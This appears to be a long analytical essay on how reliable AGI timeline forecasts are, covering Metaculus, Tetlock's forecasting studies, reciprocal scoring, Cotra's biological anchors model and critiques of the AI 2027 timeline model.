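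The Metaculus question could resolve earlier or later than AGI arrives in the sense most people care about. To meet its criteria, a single system would have to pass the two-hour Turing test, assemble a model car from written instructions, and score highly on exam questions and programming problems. Assembling the car requires robotics, which most definitions of AGI leave out, so AI could match skilled humans at every office job and still not count. A system could also meet the criteria but do many jobs badly.

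Metaculus users have also forecast AI questions that have since resolved. An early count found 13 with forecasts from a year before they resolved. The users' combined forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.254 on these, slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always saying 50%. The equivalent score on 334 questions about all subjects was 0.145, so AI seems to have been an unusually hard subject. But Metaculus's own combination of the users' forecasts, which gave more weight to people with good records, scored 0.107 on the AI questions. If that difference is real, some users knew a good deal that the ordinary combined forecast did not reflect. With only 13 questions, though, a few surprising results could have produced much of the difference.

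### Named people and named years

Forecasters who regularly publish timelines also leave a record of how their views change. In 2023, Kokotajlo's median for AI that could replace 99% of fully remote jobs was 2027, while Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, expected it much later. Forethought reports that by early 2026 Kokotajlo's dates had moved later and Erdil's earlier. Each had apparently seen evidence that the other was closer to the truth than he had thought. The AI Futures estimates then moved earlier again during 2026, so the slower progress that had lengthened Kokotajlo's timeline was not a steady trend.

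The year in the title of *AI 2027* has not yet arrived. Ord expects that if it passes without incident, many people will dismiss the people who wrote the scenario, and perhaps everyone who worries about AGI arriving soon. That would be too harsh a judgment of Kokotajlo's forecast, since his early-2026 probability distribution made AGI unlikely even by 2028. It would be fairer to judge someone that way if they had said AGI was nearly certain to arrive in 2027.

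Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has made some of the boldest dated claims. In January 2025 he wrote that AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" was most likely to arrive in 2026 or 2027. A month later he said that AI would resemble a country of geniuses in a data centre "possibly" by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly by 2030. "Most likely" implies a probability above 50%, so the first claim can be tested at the end of 2027. Only the 2030 date in the second claim could prove him badly wrong, because "possibly" is compatible with almost any outcome.

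As of November 2026, more than a year of the period Amodei named remains. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) argues that the leading companies are close to handing AI the work of carrying out AI research, such as writing code and preparing training data. Anthropic estimates that AI at least collaborates in more than 90% of its research work, and OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of effort by AI agents for each workday of human labour. These figures make Amodei's claim more believable than it would be if progress had stalled. But they come from the companies themselves, and they don't show that AI is smarter than nearly everyone at nearly everything, because they cover one kind of work, in which people may still do the hardest part.

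In mid-March 2025 he also predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within six months. In November 2026, 14 months after that deadline, Anthropic reported that its AI model, Claude, had written more than 90% of the code the company was adding to its own software. Anthropic is only one company, and it has every reason to use Claude heavily. His prediction was wrong about programmers in general, but it was far closer to where a leading AI company was heading than a prediction that AI would never write most of that company's code.

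Vague definitions make such claims easier to defend. jessicata's *2025 in AI predictions* lists what seems to be a prediction of Nobel-worthy discoveries in late 2026 or early 2027. A reader commented that it covers only tasks that would take a Nobel laureate hours or days, whereas such discoveries take years. The economist Tyler Cowen said in April 2025 that o3, an OpenAI model, was already AGI. By his standard, every forecast of a later date was too late, though the question is still open by most other people's standards.

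### Random error and error in one direction

Averaging forecasts cancels out much of the error when some dates are too early and others are too late. If nearly all the forecasts are wrong in the same direction, averaging won't help, but a reader who knows the direction can correct for the error.

Suppose each forecaster's error consists of a shared bias *b* and an independent random part with standard deviation *s*. The average of *n* forecasts then has an expected squared error of

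*b*² + *s*²/*n*.

If forecasters share a bias of three years and their random errors have a standard deviation of 12 years, the typical error is about 12.4 years for one forecaster (the square root of 9 + 144). It is 4.2 years for the average of 16 forecasters and 3.0 for the average of 1,600. Adding more forecasters can't bring it below three years. The latest survey of researchers had 1,580 respondents, enough to remove most of the random error, but its two questions still gave dates 56 years apart. At least one of the questions must produce biased answers, and surveying another thousand researchers wouldn't reveal which one to believe.

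Forecasts of benchmark scores and other near-term progress have mostly been too low, as Todd found. The AI Futures team's own model also underestimated progress in 2026. Amodei's forecast about code, however, was too high.

The evidence is mixed on whether forecasts of AGI dates have been too early or too late. All the forecasts that have failed were too early, but a forecast that is too late can't fail until AGI arrives. The surveys and Metaculus suggest that forecasts from before 2022 were too late, at least judging by current answers to the same questions. Each year without AGI rules out some early dates, which normally moves the median later, yet these medians moved earlier. However, a few large shifts could mean either that people had been slow to take in the evidence or that they received surprising news. Only slowness to take in the evidence would be a reason to expect further shifts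 in the same direction.

The fact that people underestimated benchmark progress is not enough reason to move AGI forecasts earlier by the same amount. A forecaster might have predicted in 2022 that AI would master a difficult set of tests by 2030 and become AGI ten years later, in 2040. If AI masters the tests in 2026 and the rest still takes ten years, AGI will arrive in 2036, and both of her dates will have been too late. But AI may have mastered the tests early because they were easier than she thought and left out much of what people do at work. If the rest takes 16 years, AGI will arrive in 2042, and her AGI date will have been too early even though she underestimated progress on the tests.

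## Does forecasting skill carry over to AGI?

Nobody has a track record of forecasting AGI's arrival, so anyone comparing forecasters has to judge them by how well they predict other things. The psychologist Philip Tetlock has measured forecasting skill since the 1980s, mostly on political and economic questions. He found that some people forecast much better than others, but how much better depends on the subject and how far ahead they are forecasting.

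### From one month to five years

In his first large project, *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock collected about 28,000 predictions from 284 experts between 1984 and 2003. He asked each expert about four countries, two within their speciality and two outside it. Most questions offered three possible futures. In a stable democracy, for example, the largest party in the legislature might lose that position at the next election, keep it or strengthen it. Someone guessing at random would be right a third of the time, which gave Tetlock a minimum standard for the experts.

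*How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019), a review for Open Philanthropy, reports how the experts' accuracy changed as they forecast further ahead. The table converts their scores into percentages.

| | One or two years ahead | Mostly three to five years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Typical gap between stated probability and actual frequency, within speciality | 15 points | 16 points |
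| The same, outside speciality | 15 points | 14 points |
| Share of the variation in outcomes that forecasts predicted, within speciality | 16% | 13% |
| The same, outside speciality | 14% | 13% |

Tetlock later wrote that accuracy in this project "declined toward chance five years out". Muehlhauser had expected a larger decline than the scores show. More discouragingly, people did about as well on countries they hadn't studied as on those they had. They also had trouble beating simple extrapolation from base rates when predicting economic indicators and changes of leader or policy. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) calls it an exaggeration to conclude, as some reviewers did, that experts do no better than chimps throwing darts.

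Tetlock's next project, the Good Judgment Project, identified the first superforecasters in a tournament funded by a US intelligence research agency. Most of its questions resolved within one to six months. Open Philanthropy describes an unpublished report from the project on how often forecasters leaned towards the right answer at different times before a question closed. About 375 days before closing, ordinary forecasters did no better than chance, while superforecasters did much better than chance and about as well as they did at 125 days. Superforecasters' skill therefore lasts for a year, but most of the disagreement about AGI concerns dates further away than that.

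### Forecasts that took 25 years to check

Muehlhauser wanted to know how forecasts looking ten or more years ahead had turned out, and found that most old ones can't be scored, many because they are too vague. One forecast from 1964 was that automation would advance to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. Muehlhauser asks whether that would include a machine that did well on IQ tests but could do nothing else, or one that beat people at chess. Another forecast from the same year predicted a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991. The internet might count, but the decade in which it fulfilled the forecast depends on whether "wide access" means thousands, millions or billions of users.

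Even precise forecasts were hard to learn from. Few forecasters said how confident they were, and hardly anyone had recorded what a simple method would have predicted at the time. Most forecasters had little reason to expect anyone to check their forecasts. Muehlhauser commissioned a study of more than 400 old forecasts, but its scoring rules produced odd results. For example, a 1975 forecast described the antennas that deep-space stations would have in 1985. It counted as wrong by 13 years because the stations had had those antennas since 1972.

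Tetlock had avoided most of these problems in a small side project. In 1988 and 1997 he asked people for the probability that particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers, after at least one test explosion, within five, ten and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about changes to borders. The last forecast period ended in 2022. Tetlock and his co-authors then compared the forecasters' Brier scores (lower is better) with those of a baseline that always used the actual frequency of such changes as its forecast. Nobody could have known that frequency in advance.

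| Question | Years ahead | Specialists | Other forecasters | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers | 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| | 10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| | 25 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Changed borders | 5 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| | 10 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| | 25 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

This is the best evidence that people can forecast anything political 25 years ahead. Nuclear specialists gave an average probability of 72% to changes that happened within 25 years and 9% to those that didn't, compared with 52% and 13% for other forecasters. On border changes, specialists had no advantage, and everyone's errors grew with the forecast horizon about 2.5 times as fast as on nuclear questions.

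The evidence is thin, though. Only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and the nuclear results depend on three countries (India, Pakistan and North Korea). Tetlock and colleagues say they chose subjects that change slowly to give forecasters a reasonable chance of being right. The forecasters also had to choose from 11 probabilities spaced ten percentage points apart, and 65% of their answers were zero. But they had only about a minute for each country and might have done better with more time.

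A single event could also have changed which forecasters looked skilful. In 1997, nuclear specialists put the chance of a nuclear weapon being used in combat within ten years at 5%, and the other forecasters put it at 13%. None was used, so the specialists scored better. If one had been used, they would have scored worse. Either way, we wouldn't know whose probability had been more reasonable.

Tetlock and colleagues suggest that specialists did better on nuclear weapons because scientists understand how to build a bomb far better than anyone understands why borders change. A forecaster in 1997 could ask whether a country had a weapons programme, whether it felt threatened, and whether allies or sanctions might stop it. AGI is similar in that companies are openly trying to build it and outsiders can follow their spending. But several countries had already built nuclear weapons by 1997, while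 nobody has built AGI or knows everything that building it will require. Its arrival is therefore harder to forecast than the spread of nuclear weapons, and perhaps harder than border changes, since history has many examples of those.

### What might carry over

Some good forecasting habits should help with any subject. Research on shorter-range questions has found that better forecasters revise their estimates more sensibly when they get new evidence and distinguish more finely between degrees of uncertainty. They can do both when forecasting AGI.

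Another useful habit is adding up risk correctly over time. If an event has the same chance *f* of happening in each period, and the periods are independent, its chance of happening within *T* periods is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*.

If a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving within five years, and the same chance in each later five-year period if it hasn't yet arrived, they should give it 19% within ten years and 41% within 25. In Tetlock's long-range study, people tended to raise their estimates too little as the period got longer. Nuclear specialists came closest to this calculation, and they were also the most accurate. Anyone can check an AGI timeline in the same way. The chance needn't be constant, but a forecaster who says 10% within five years and 12% within 25 should be able to explain why AGI would become so much less likely after the first five.

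Knowledge of AI may carry over too. Even Narayanan and Kapoor trust forecasts of AI milestones from people who predicted earlier ones well. Someone who correctly predicted how quickly AI would learn to write software, and how soon companies would rely on it, has shown some understanding of the process that might lead to AGI.

The main argument against carry-over is that forecasting skill is often specific to a subject, which is why Narayanan and Kapoor don't trust good election forecasters to predict extinction. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament suggests that the same problem affects forecasts of AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that participants underestimated AI's progress on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and that superforecasters underestimated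 it the most, despite their good records on other subjects.

Someone who is good at predicting AI systems' test scores may be bad at predicting when AGI will arrive. A test score a year from now depends mostly on research already under way. AGI's date could also depend on the supply of chips, investors' patience, government policy and ideas nobody has had yet, and these affect one another. Forecasters get no feedback on how well they weigh these factors together. If election forecasters all favoured incumbents, a few elections would reveal the bias, but forecasters who all expect AGI too early or too late can go on doing so for decades.

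A good forecasting record is therefore some evidence of skill at forecasting AGI, and stronger evidence if it comes from forecasts about AI made several years ahead. Tetlock and colleagues note that people who give such records no weight must be certain that an abrupt change has made the past useless as a guide. Few critics of AGI forecasts could defend that much certainty. But a superforecaster's record of predicting elections three months ahead is only weak evidence that her AGI date is better than anyone else's.

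### The forecaster who never says less than 1%

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that even if skill carried over perfectly, a track record couldn't show whether a forecaster exaggerates very small probabilities.

They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event they are asked about, with those probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. One always gives that probability. The other does too, except that she never goes below 1%, even when the true probability is one in a million. They ask how many questions it would take for the truthful forecaster to have a 95% chance of getting the better score.

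Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that detecting the floor's effect would take around a hundred million questions under the logarithmic score, which penalises a forecaster by the negative logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened. The floor matters on only one question in 100, and on those questions it worsens her score very little on average, so the gap between the average scores with and without the floor is proportional to the square of the floor. The number of questions needed to detect a gap is proportional to the inverse square of its size, so a floor of 1/100 requires about 100⁴ questions. Under the Brier score, the gap is proportional to the cube of the floor, and the number rises to about 100⁶, or a trillion.

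These numbers are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, so one may score better by luck. If they answered the same questions, their scores would be identical on 99 out of 100, and most of the luck would cancel out. I estimate that, in the same set-up, this would reduce the number of questions needed to roughly 100,000 under either score.

That is still more than three times the number of predictions Tetlock collected from all his experts in two decades. The objection therefore holds for extinction estimates, where people disagree about whether the chance is 1% or one in a million.

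It matters much less for most arrival dates, because the probabilities in dispute are larger. Suppose the true chance of each event in some set is 20%, and that one forecaster says 20% every time while another says 40%. When an event happens, the 40% forecaster's Brier score is better by 0.28 (0.36 against 0.64). When it doesn't, his score is worse by 0.12 (0.16 against 0.04). On average he does worse by 0.04, with a standard deviation of 0.16. A 95% chance that the better forecaster comes out ahead requires the average gap to be 1.645 standard errors above zero, so the number of questions needed is about

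(1.645 × 0.16 / 0.04)² ≈ 43.

A keen forecaster could answer 43 questions in a few months. The difficulty is finding 43 events that are independent and comparable to AGI's arrival. Questions about AI milestones are the obvious candidates, but their outcomes tend to move together, since one good year for AI research can make many of them come true at once. If every pair of outcomes has a correlation of 0.1, then *n* questions are worth only

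*n* / (1 + 0.1(*n* − 1))

independent ones. By this formula 43 questions are worth about eight, and no number of them is ever worth more than ten. Forecasters would need to answer questions spread over many years, including some in which progress was slow, before their records could separate 20% from 40%.

### Scoring forecasters against one another

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to score forecasts without using outcomes. Skilled forecasters are divided into two groups, and each person is rewarded for predicting the other group's median forecast. If everyone expects the other group to work hard and get close to the truth, the best way to match its median is to do the same.

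The method can also reward forecasters who make little effort. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie estimating how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. Each could say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search or 500 million after careful modelling. They win a prize only if all three agree, so they could win by all saying zero. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always models carefully, and that careful modelling leads everyone to the same number, their only sensible choice is to model carefully too.

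Karger and colleagues tested the method in June 2021 on ten questions about the end of that month, including Covid cases, the weather and oil prices. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups. The first group was offered prizes for accuracy, the second was offered prizes for matching a panel of superforecasters, and the third was told that nobody would score their answers. On the main measure, the first two groups were equally accurate, and both did better than the third. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of estimates, the second group did slightly worse than the first.

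In that experiment the superforecasters were more accurate than the other participants, so people who tried to match them had a good target. With AGI, nobody knows whether the panel is accurate. The mathematical model behind the method assumes that each forecaster's information is right on average. If everyone's information points to a date ten years too late, the forecasters will agree with one another and collect their prizes, and anyone who notices the error and corrects for it will lose money.

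Karger and colleagues answer that forecasters with strong records are unlikely to share a bias, since superforecasters have been well calibrated on many subjects. This reply assumes that their skill carries over to AGI, which is in doubt. Karger and colleagues also worry that a forecaster will leave out something she knows because the other group may not know it. They recommend large teams, because if each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%. This works for an obscure article, but probably not for an AI company's unpublished results, which outsiders may have no chance of finding.

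Forecasters may also have easier ways to predict one another than studying the evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that participants in one tournament can easily copy the published medians from the previous one. For AGI dates, the Metaculus median is available at any time. Scores also depend on whose forecasts participants are asked to predict. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that specialists and superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament still disagreed at the end, so the probability of extinction that earned a good score could be much lower for a participant predicting the superforecasters than for one predicting the specialists. The tournament used reciprocal scoring for some of its prizes, but according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, it mostly relied on people with good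 records to give their honest opinions.

In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend reciprocal scoring as a supplement to ordinary scoring, but acknowledge that the gains in information may be modest and limited to the next one to five years. A tournament could use outcomes to score AI questions that resolve within that period, and reciprocal scoring for later AGI dates. Forecasters who did well on the short-term questions would make a better panel for the AGI questions, but their dates could still all be too early or all too late.

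## Is a flawed timeline model better than none?

Asking forecasters to predict one another can't reveal an error they all share. A written model is easier to check, because critics can compare some of its assumptions with events years before AGI arrives. Critics have checked Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological anchors model in this way, as well as the model that the AI Futures Project published alongside *AI 2027* in April 2025. Both contained serious mistakes, and people who know them well still disagree about how useful the models were.

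### How biological anchors reached mid-century

Cotra defined transformative AI as AI with at least as large an effect as the Industrial Revolution. She used a weighted average of her comparisons with brains and evolution to estimate how many arithmetic operations it would take to train such an AI. Training GPT-3, then the most advanced language model, had taken about 10^23 operations.

She then projected how fast developers would close the gap. Companies were spending more on AI and computing was getting cheaper, so training runs would grow. Researchers were also finding better methods, which let developers get the same result with fewer operations. Cotra combined these trends into one quantity, effective compute. A training run ten times as large counts as a tenfold increase, and so does a method that needs a tenth of the operations. If effective compute grows by a factor of *g* each year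 and has to grow by a factor of *R* in total, the wait in years is

log *R* / log *g*.

Cotra's model gave a median of 2050, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026), Scott Alexander asked why that date had come to look about 20 years too late. He relied on John Crox's comparison of Epoch AI's figures for what actually happened with the assumptions of Cotra and of Tom Davidson, who later extended her model. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, and it grew 10.7-fold. They were close on spending and the price of computing, but they expected better methods to multiply effective compute by only about 1.3 a year, when the real figure was about 3.0.

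Alexander estimates that AGI is about 12 orders of magnitude away. The table shows how long an increase of that size takes at different growth rates, and how much each correction matters.

| Assumption | Growth in computing power | Growth from better methods | Growth in effective compute | Years needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As expected | 2.8 | 1.3 | 3.6 | 22 |
| Correct computing power only | 3.6 | 1.3 | 4.7 | 18 |
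| Correct methods only | 2.8 | 3.0 | 8.3 | 13 |
| Correct both | 3.6 | 3.0 | 10.7 | 12 |

(The two uses of the figure 3.6 are a coincidence.) Starting from 2020, the uncorrected calculation gives 2042. Cotra's median was later because her full model involved more than one division. The corrections have a similar effect on a full model, though. When Crox put the new growth rates into Davidson's version, its date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030.

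Cotra based her estimate of how fast methods would improve mainly on one study, in which Hernandez and Brown measured how many operations it took to match AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012. The number fell 44-fold in seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year. Cotra reduced this to 1.3, reasoning that researchers can work directly on a narrow test with a clear score, whereas nobody could yet measure progress on a transformative system. If she had kept 1.7, the 22 years in the table would have been 18. The rest of the error came from the choice of test. Later research found that measured progress can be ten times as fast on hard tasks as on easy ones, and matching AlexNet had become easy. Cotra had warned readers that she spent less time on this input than on any other.

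### One bad input or a bad method?

Alexander finds this history encouraging. Cotra assumed that AI would improve as effective compute grew, and that this growth would be steady enough to measure. Both assumptions have held since 2020. The biological comparisons that critics mocked turned out to matter little. The model's dates barely change if it keeps only the most plausible one, an AI that needs about as much computing as a brain and can work on tasks lasting hours to days. With one or two growth rates corrected, the model would have produced roughly the same forecast in 2020 that many specialists hold now.

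The weakness in this defence is that it relies on hindsight. Anyone can rescue a model with several inputs by changing one of them once the answer is known, so the defence depends on whether people could have found the bad input in advance. Some people nearly did. The blogger nostalgebraist pointed out that Cotra's forecast of better methods rested on a single paper about image classifiers, but he mentioned this in passing and mainly criticised her reliance on cheaper computing. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, correctly guessed that methods would improve faster than she expected, but he had two more years of data.

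Hobbhahn also thought the model was overconfident, because it used single values for inputs that Cotra was unsure about. Suppose she had considered yearly gains of 1.3, 1.7 and 3.0 equally plausible. With her other inputs unchanged, the simple calculation would have given waits of 22, 18 and 13 years, which means a one-in-three chance of a date around 2033. Her published model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical median. If she had carried her doubts about that input through to the final answer, she could have made a much better forecast without knowing which value was right.

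Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the dangers of AI, objected to the whole method. He distrusted the biological comparisons. He also argued that if existing methods would only succeed in the 2050s, people would find better ones before then, which would make the calculation irrelevant. In a reply to Alexander on the forum LessWrong, another writer sided with Yudkowsky, arguing that numbers someone invents for a process they don't understand have no connection with reality, however carefully they are combined.

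The reply compares Cotra's method with a Fermi estimate, which multiplies several rough guesses. If five guesses are each off by a factor of two, in random directions, their product will typically be off by a factor of 2^√5, or about 4.7. That is good for a calculation made without collecting any data, but the method fails if one guess is far worse than the rest. Errors in growth rates are especially dangerous because they compound. Using an annual growth factor of 1.3 instead of 3.0 puts the result off by a factor of 2.3 after one year and more than 20,000 after 12 years.

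Averaging Cotra's comparisons may not help either. One of them counted all the computation that animals' nervous systems performed during evolution, and nematode worms accounted for more than 90% of it. Alexander argues that the extreme comparisons cancel out. The LessWrong reply compares this to an economist whose growth forecast includes a 10% chance of the Second Coming and a 10% chance of generous aliens. These might cancel out too, but a prime minister would stop trusting the economist's other numbers. The error that mattered most in Cotra's forecast supports a milder version of this complaint. Averaging couldn't have removed it, because all the comparisons relied on the same thin evidence about better methods.

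The two sides also disagree about whether Yudkowsky's new approach has already arrived. Since 2024 companies have trained models to reason at length before answering, and the LessWrong reply credits this with much of the recent speed-up. Alexander considers it too small a change to count. The dispute shows that effective compute is loosely defined. If every discovery counts as a better method, no discovery could show the framework was wrong, and its success is partly a matter of definition.

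AGI hasn't arrived, so events have refuted Cotra's growth rates but not yet her date. The corrected model's agreement with current forecasts is weaker support than it looks, because the AI Futures Project and others built on the same framework. Still, several of her inputs were about right, which makes it hard to maintain that her numbers had no connection with reality. Yudkowsky expected earlier dates than Cotra did, and so far his expectation looks better. But he offered no comparable calculation, so nobody can replace one of his assumptions with a measurement and see what follows, as Crox did with hers.

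Cruder calculations had also given earlier dates than Cotra's. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, each compared computers with the brain and predicted AGI in the late 2020s. The AI Futures Project thinks this approach has a surprisingly good record. But the roboticist Hans Moravec used it in 1988 to predict human-level AI on supercomputers by 2010, and he was wrong. People are more likely to remember the predictions that still look plausible. Cotra's extra detail gave critics more to check, but it didn't make her date look more accurate than the cruder ones do now.

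### A curve that reaches infinity

*AI 2027* had a different purpose. In the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says his team wrote the scenario because they knew of no good one that followed events all the way through. They added a model to show why they thought 2027 was a plausible date. It forecast when the leading company would have a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply.

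The simpler of its two methods extended a trend from METR, which measures how long a task AI can handle. A system has an 80% time horizon of one hour if it succeeds at 80% of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour. The model started from a horizon of 15 minutes that doubled in about 4.5 months. It gave a 45% weight to "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. In that case *n* doublings take

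4.5 × (1 − 0.9^*n*) / 0.1 = 45 × (1 − 0.9^*n*) months.

This can never exceed 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite in under four years. In June 2025 titotal, a computational physicist, published a long critique that began with this curve. The curve's strangest feature is that its starting point matters so little. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of about ten years, while his co-author Nikola Jurkovic thought 1.5 months would be enough. The table compares their thresholds, assuming 2,000 working hours a year and omitting the model's other adjustments.

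| Horizon today | Horizon needed | Doublings | Months at a constant 4.5 per doubling | Months if each doubling is 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1.5 months | 10 | 45 | 29 |
| 15 minutes | 10 years | 16 | 73 | 37 |
| 15 nanoseconds | 1.5 months | 46 | 206 | 45 |
| 15 nanoseconds | 10 years | 52 | 234 | 45 |

An AI that could only manage tasks lasting 15 nanoseconds would be 60 billion times further from the goal, yet under the superexponential curve with Jurkovic's threshold, it would get there only about 15 months later. This suggested to titotal that the curve determined the forecast almost regardless of the data.

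Lifland and Kokotajlo (2025), in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, answer that the test changes the starting horizon but wrongly leaves the doubling time alone. In their model, doubling gets faster as AI becomes more capable. If doubling from 15 minutes takes 4.5 months, each earlier doubling took longer, and an AI starting at 15 nanoseconds would need about 160 years to reach 15 minutes. The reply is logically sound, but it makes the result depend heavily on the claim that longer horizons are easier to double, which the data hardly test.

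They give two arguments for that claim. An AI that beat people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon by definition, and the trend can reach infinity in finite time only by speeding up. Long tasks also draw repeatedly on the same few skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so an AI that improves at these should improve at many long tasks at once. titotal replied that near the far end of the curve, the horizon goes from 1,000 years of work to 10,000 in about five weeks. Neither computing power nor training data would change much in that time, and the model counts AI's help to researchers separately, so it isn't clear what would cause the jump.

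The arguments for speeding up are reasonable, but they don't support 10% over other rates. Lifland tested the curve by estimating how hard various doublings would be before checking what his estimates implied. His estimates suggested that the curve sped up too much at short horizons compared with long ones. He and Kokotajlo kept the curve's form in their next model because they found nothing better that was equally simple.

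METR had only 11 data points, and many curves pass close to them. titotal drew six such curves, gave a story to justify each, and endorsed none of them.

| Story | Date on Jurkovic's threshold | Date on Lifland's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| *AI 2027*'s superexponential curve | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| The faster trend of 2024–25 continues | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
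| Growth speeds up gradually | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run trend continues | 2031 | 2035 |
| Progress levels off | Never | Never |

Lifland and Kokotajlo liked this part of the critique and wrote that it would have fitted well on their own blog. They agree that the data are consistent with many futures but, unlike titotal, think people should still say which futures seem likely.

### When the published model isn't the model

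The second method, which the authors preferred, began with RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks from METR. They fitted an S-shaped curve to AI systems' scores to estimate when AI would match the best human score, about 1.5. They set the curve's ceiling at 2.0 and reported that this choice hardly affected the result, but they had tried only values from 1.75 to 2.25. A curve with a ceiling of 1.4 would never have reached the best human score.

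titotal let a computer choose the ceiling, and it found that AI had almost reached its maximum already. Lifland reasonably rejected that answer, since it put the maximum at about 0.5 when METR's own reference solutions score 1.0. People can't read the top of an S-shaped curve from its early part, so somebody has to use judgement.

The larger problem was that the simulation never used the fitted curve. The curve gave an 80% interval of early 2026 to early 2027 for matching the best humans. Lifland instead entered his own interval, September 2025 to January 2031, and Jurkovic entered August 2025 to November 2026. Lifland said the curve had informed these estimates. A table did list them, as titotal acknowledged after first claiming they had been left out, but a reader could easily have thought the dates came from the data.

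A graph on the *AI 2027* website caused a similar misunderstanding. It showed time horizons rising steeply in 2027, and Alexander and Kokotajlo shared versions of it as new AI systems came out. According to its caption, each doubling was 15% easier, but the code used 10%. The graph also left out METR's two earliest data points and placed another at 30 minutes instead of 15. Lifland confirmed that the model hadn't produced the curve, which the team had drawn as a rough illustration of the model. He then ran simulations that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027, as in the story, and agreed that the graph didn't represent them. So a new AI system landing on the curve gave readers no evidence of whether the model was right.

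These two faults weaken the usual argument for publishing a model, which is that other people can see the assumptions and reject the ones they dislike. A reader who rejected the RE-Bench ceiling and recalculated the curve would not have changed the forecast. titotal found this out only by reading the code, which few readers would do. But the authors had published the code and offered payment for criticism, and no one could have found such a fault in a date that Kokotajlo had worked out only in his head.

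### What the corrections changed

By running the model backwards, titotal found another fault. The model included a multiplier for how much AI speeds up AI research, where 1 means no effect. For 2022 it implied a multiplier of about 0.6, as though AI had been slowing researchers down. This came from a bug in how the code filled in values between the present multiplier, about 1.1, and the 8.5 that Lifland expected from a superhuman coder. Halfway there, the code used the geometric mean,

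√(1.1 × 8.5) ≈ 3.06.

Lifland had meant to average only the part above 1, which gives

1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) ≈ 1.87.

The code therefore had AI speeding up research much too early. Lifland and Kokotajlo report that fixing this made the median arrival date for a superhuman coder nine months later. After they also addressed problems that they and another critic, Peter Johnson, had found, Lifland's median in the time-horizon method had moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. They paid titotal and Johnson $500 each. In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, Zvi Mowshowitz thanked titotal and remarked that posting a long wrong answer is the way to get such thorough criticism.

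In December 2025 the team replaced the model. With each version's inputs at their median values and superexponential growth, the date for a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. The AI Futures Project breaks the five years down as follows:

| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before it can do all the coding | 2 years |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
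| Research also depends on computing power for experiments | 1 year |
| New values for other inputs, mostly about time horizons | 1 year |

Only about seven months of the four-year shift came from new evidence that the time-horizon trend was slower than the forecasters had assumed in their old model. Nearly all the rest came from thinking harder about how AI research works. For instance, they had assumed, without noticing, that improvements never get harder to find. If careful people can move a date by four years without learning much about the world, readers shouldn't treat differences of a year or two between such models as meaningful.

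The better model hasn't clearly given better dates. All the forecasters in AI Futures' November 2026 update expected a Superhuman AI Researcher, a more demanding milestone, in 2027. If they are right, the original model with its bug came closer than either of its replacements. The bug exaggerated how much AI would help researchers early on, but other parts of the model may have offset this by understating progress. A correct date would therefore not show that the original model was sound, just as Cotra's late date doesn't show that every part of hers was wrong.

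### Acting with a bad model and acting without one

titotal's conclusion was practical. Physicists expect a model to have strong theoretical support or to match existing data before anyone relies on it, and this one had neither. titotal didn't mind people building "shoddy toy models" as an exercise, but objected to anyone "basing life decisions on them", and advised people to choose plans that would survive extreme uncertainty about AI.

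Lifland replies that people can't avoid relying on some view of when AGI will arrive. Someone considering law school would pay a lot now for a return spread over decades, so the degree is a worse investment if AGI is close. Ignoring AGI as too speculative means acting as though it is far away, while avoiding long commitments because the future is uncertain means acting as though it may be near. He also thinks the advice about extreme uncertainty is empty without numbers. Someone who thinks AGI is equally likely in each of the next 1,000 years and someone who gives some weight to company leaders' forecasts of a few years are both extremely uncertain, but they should make different plans.

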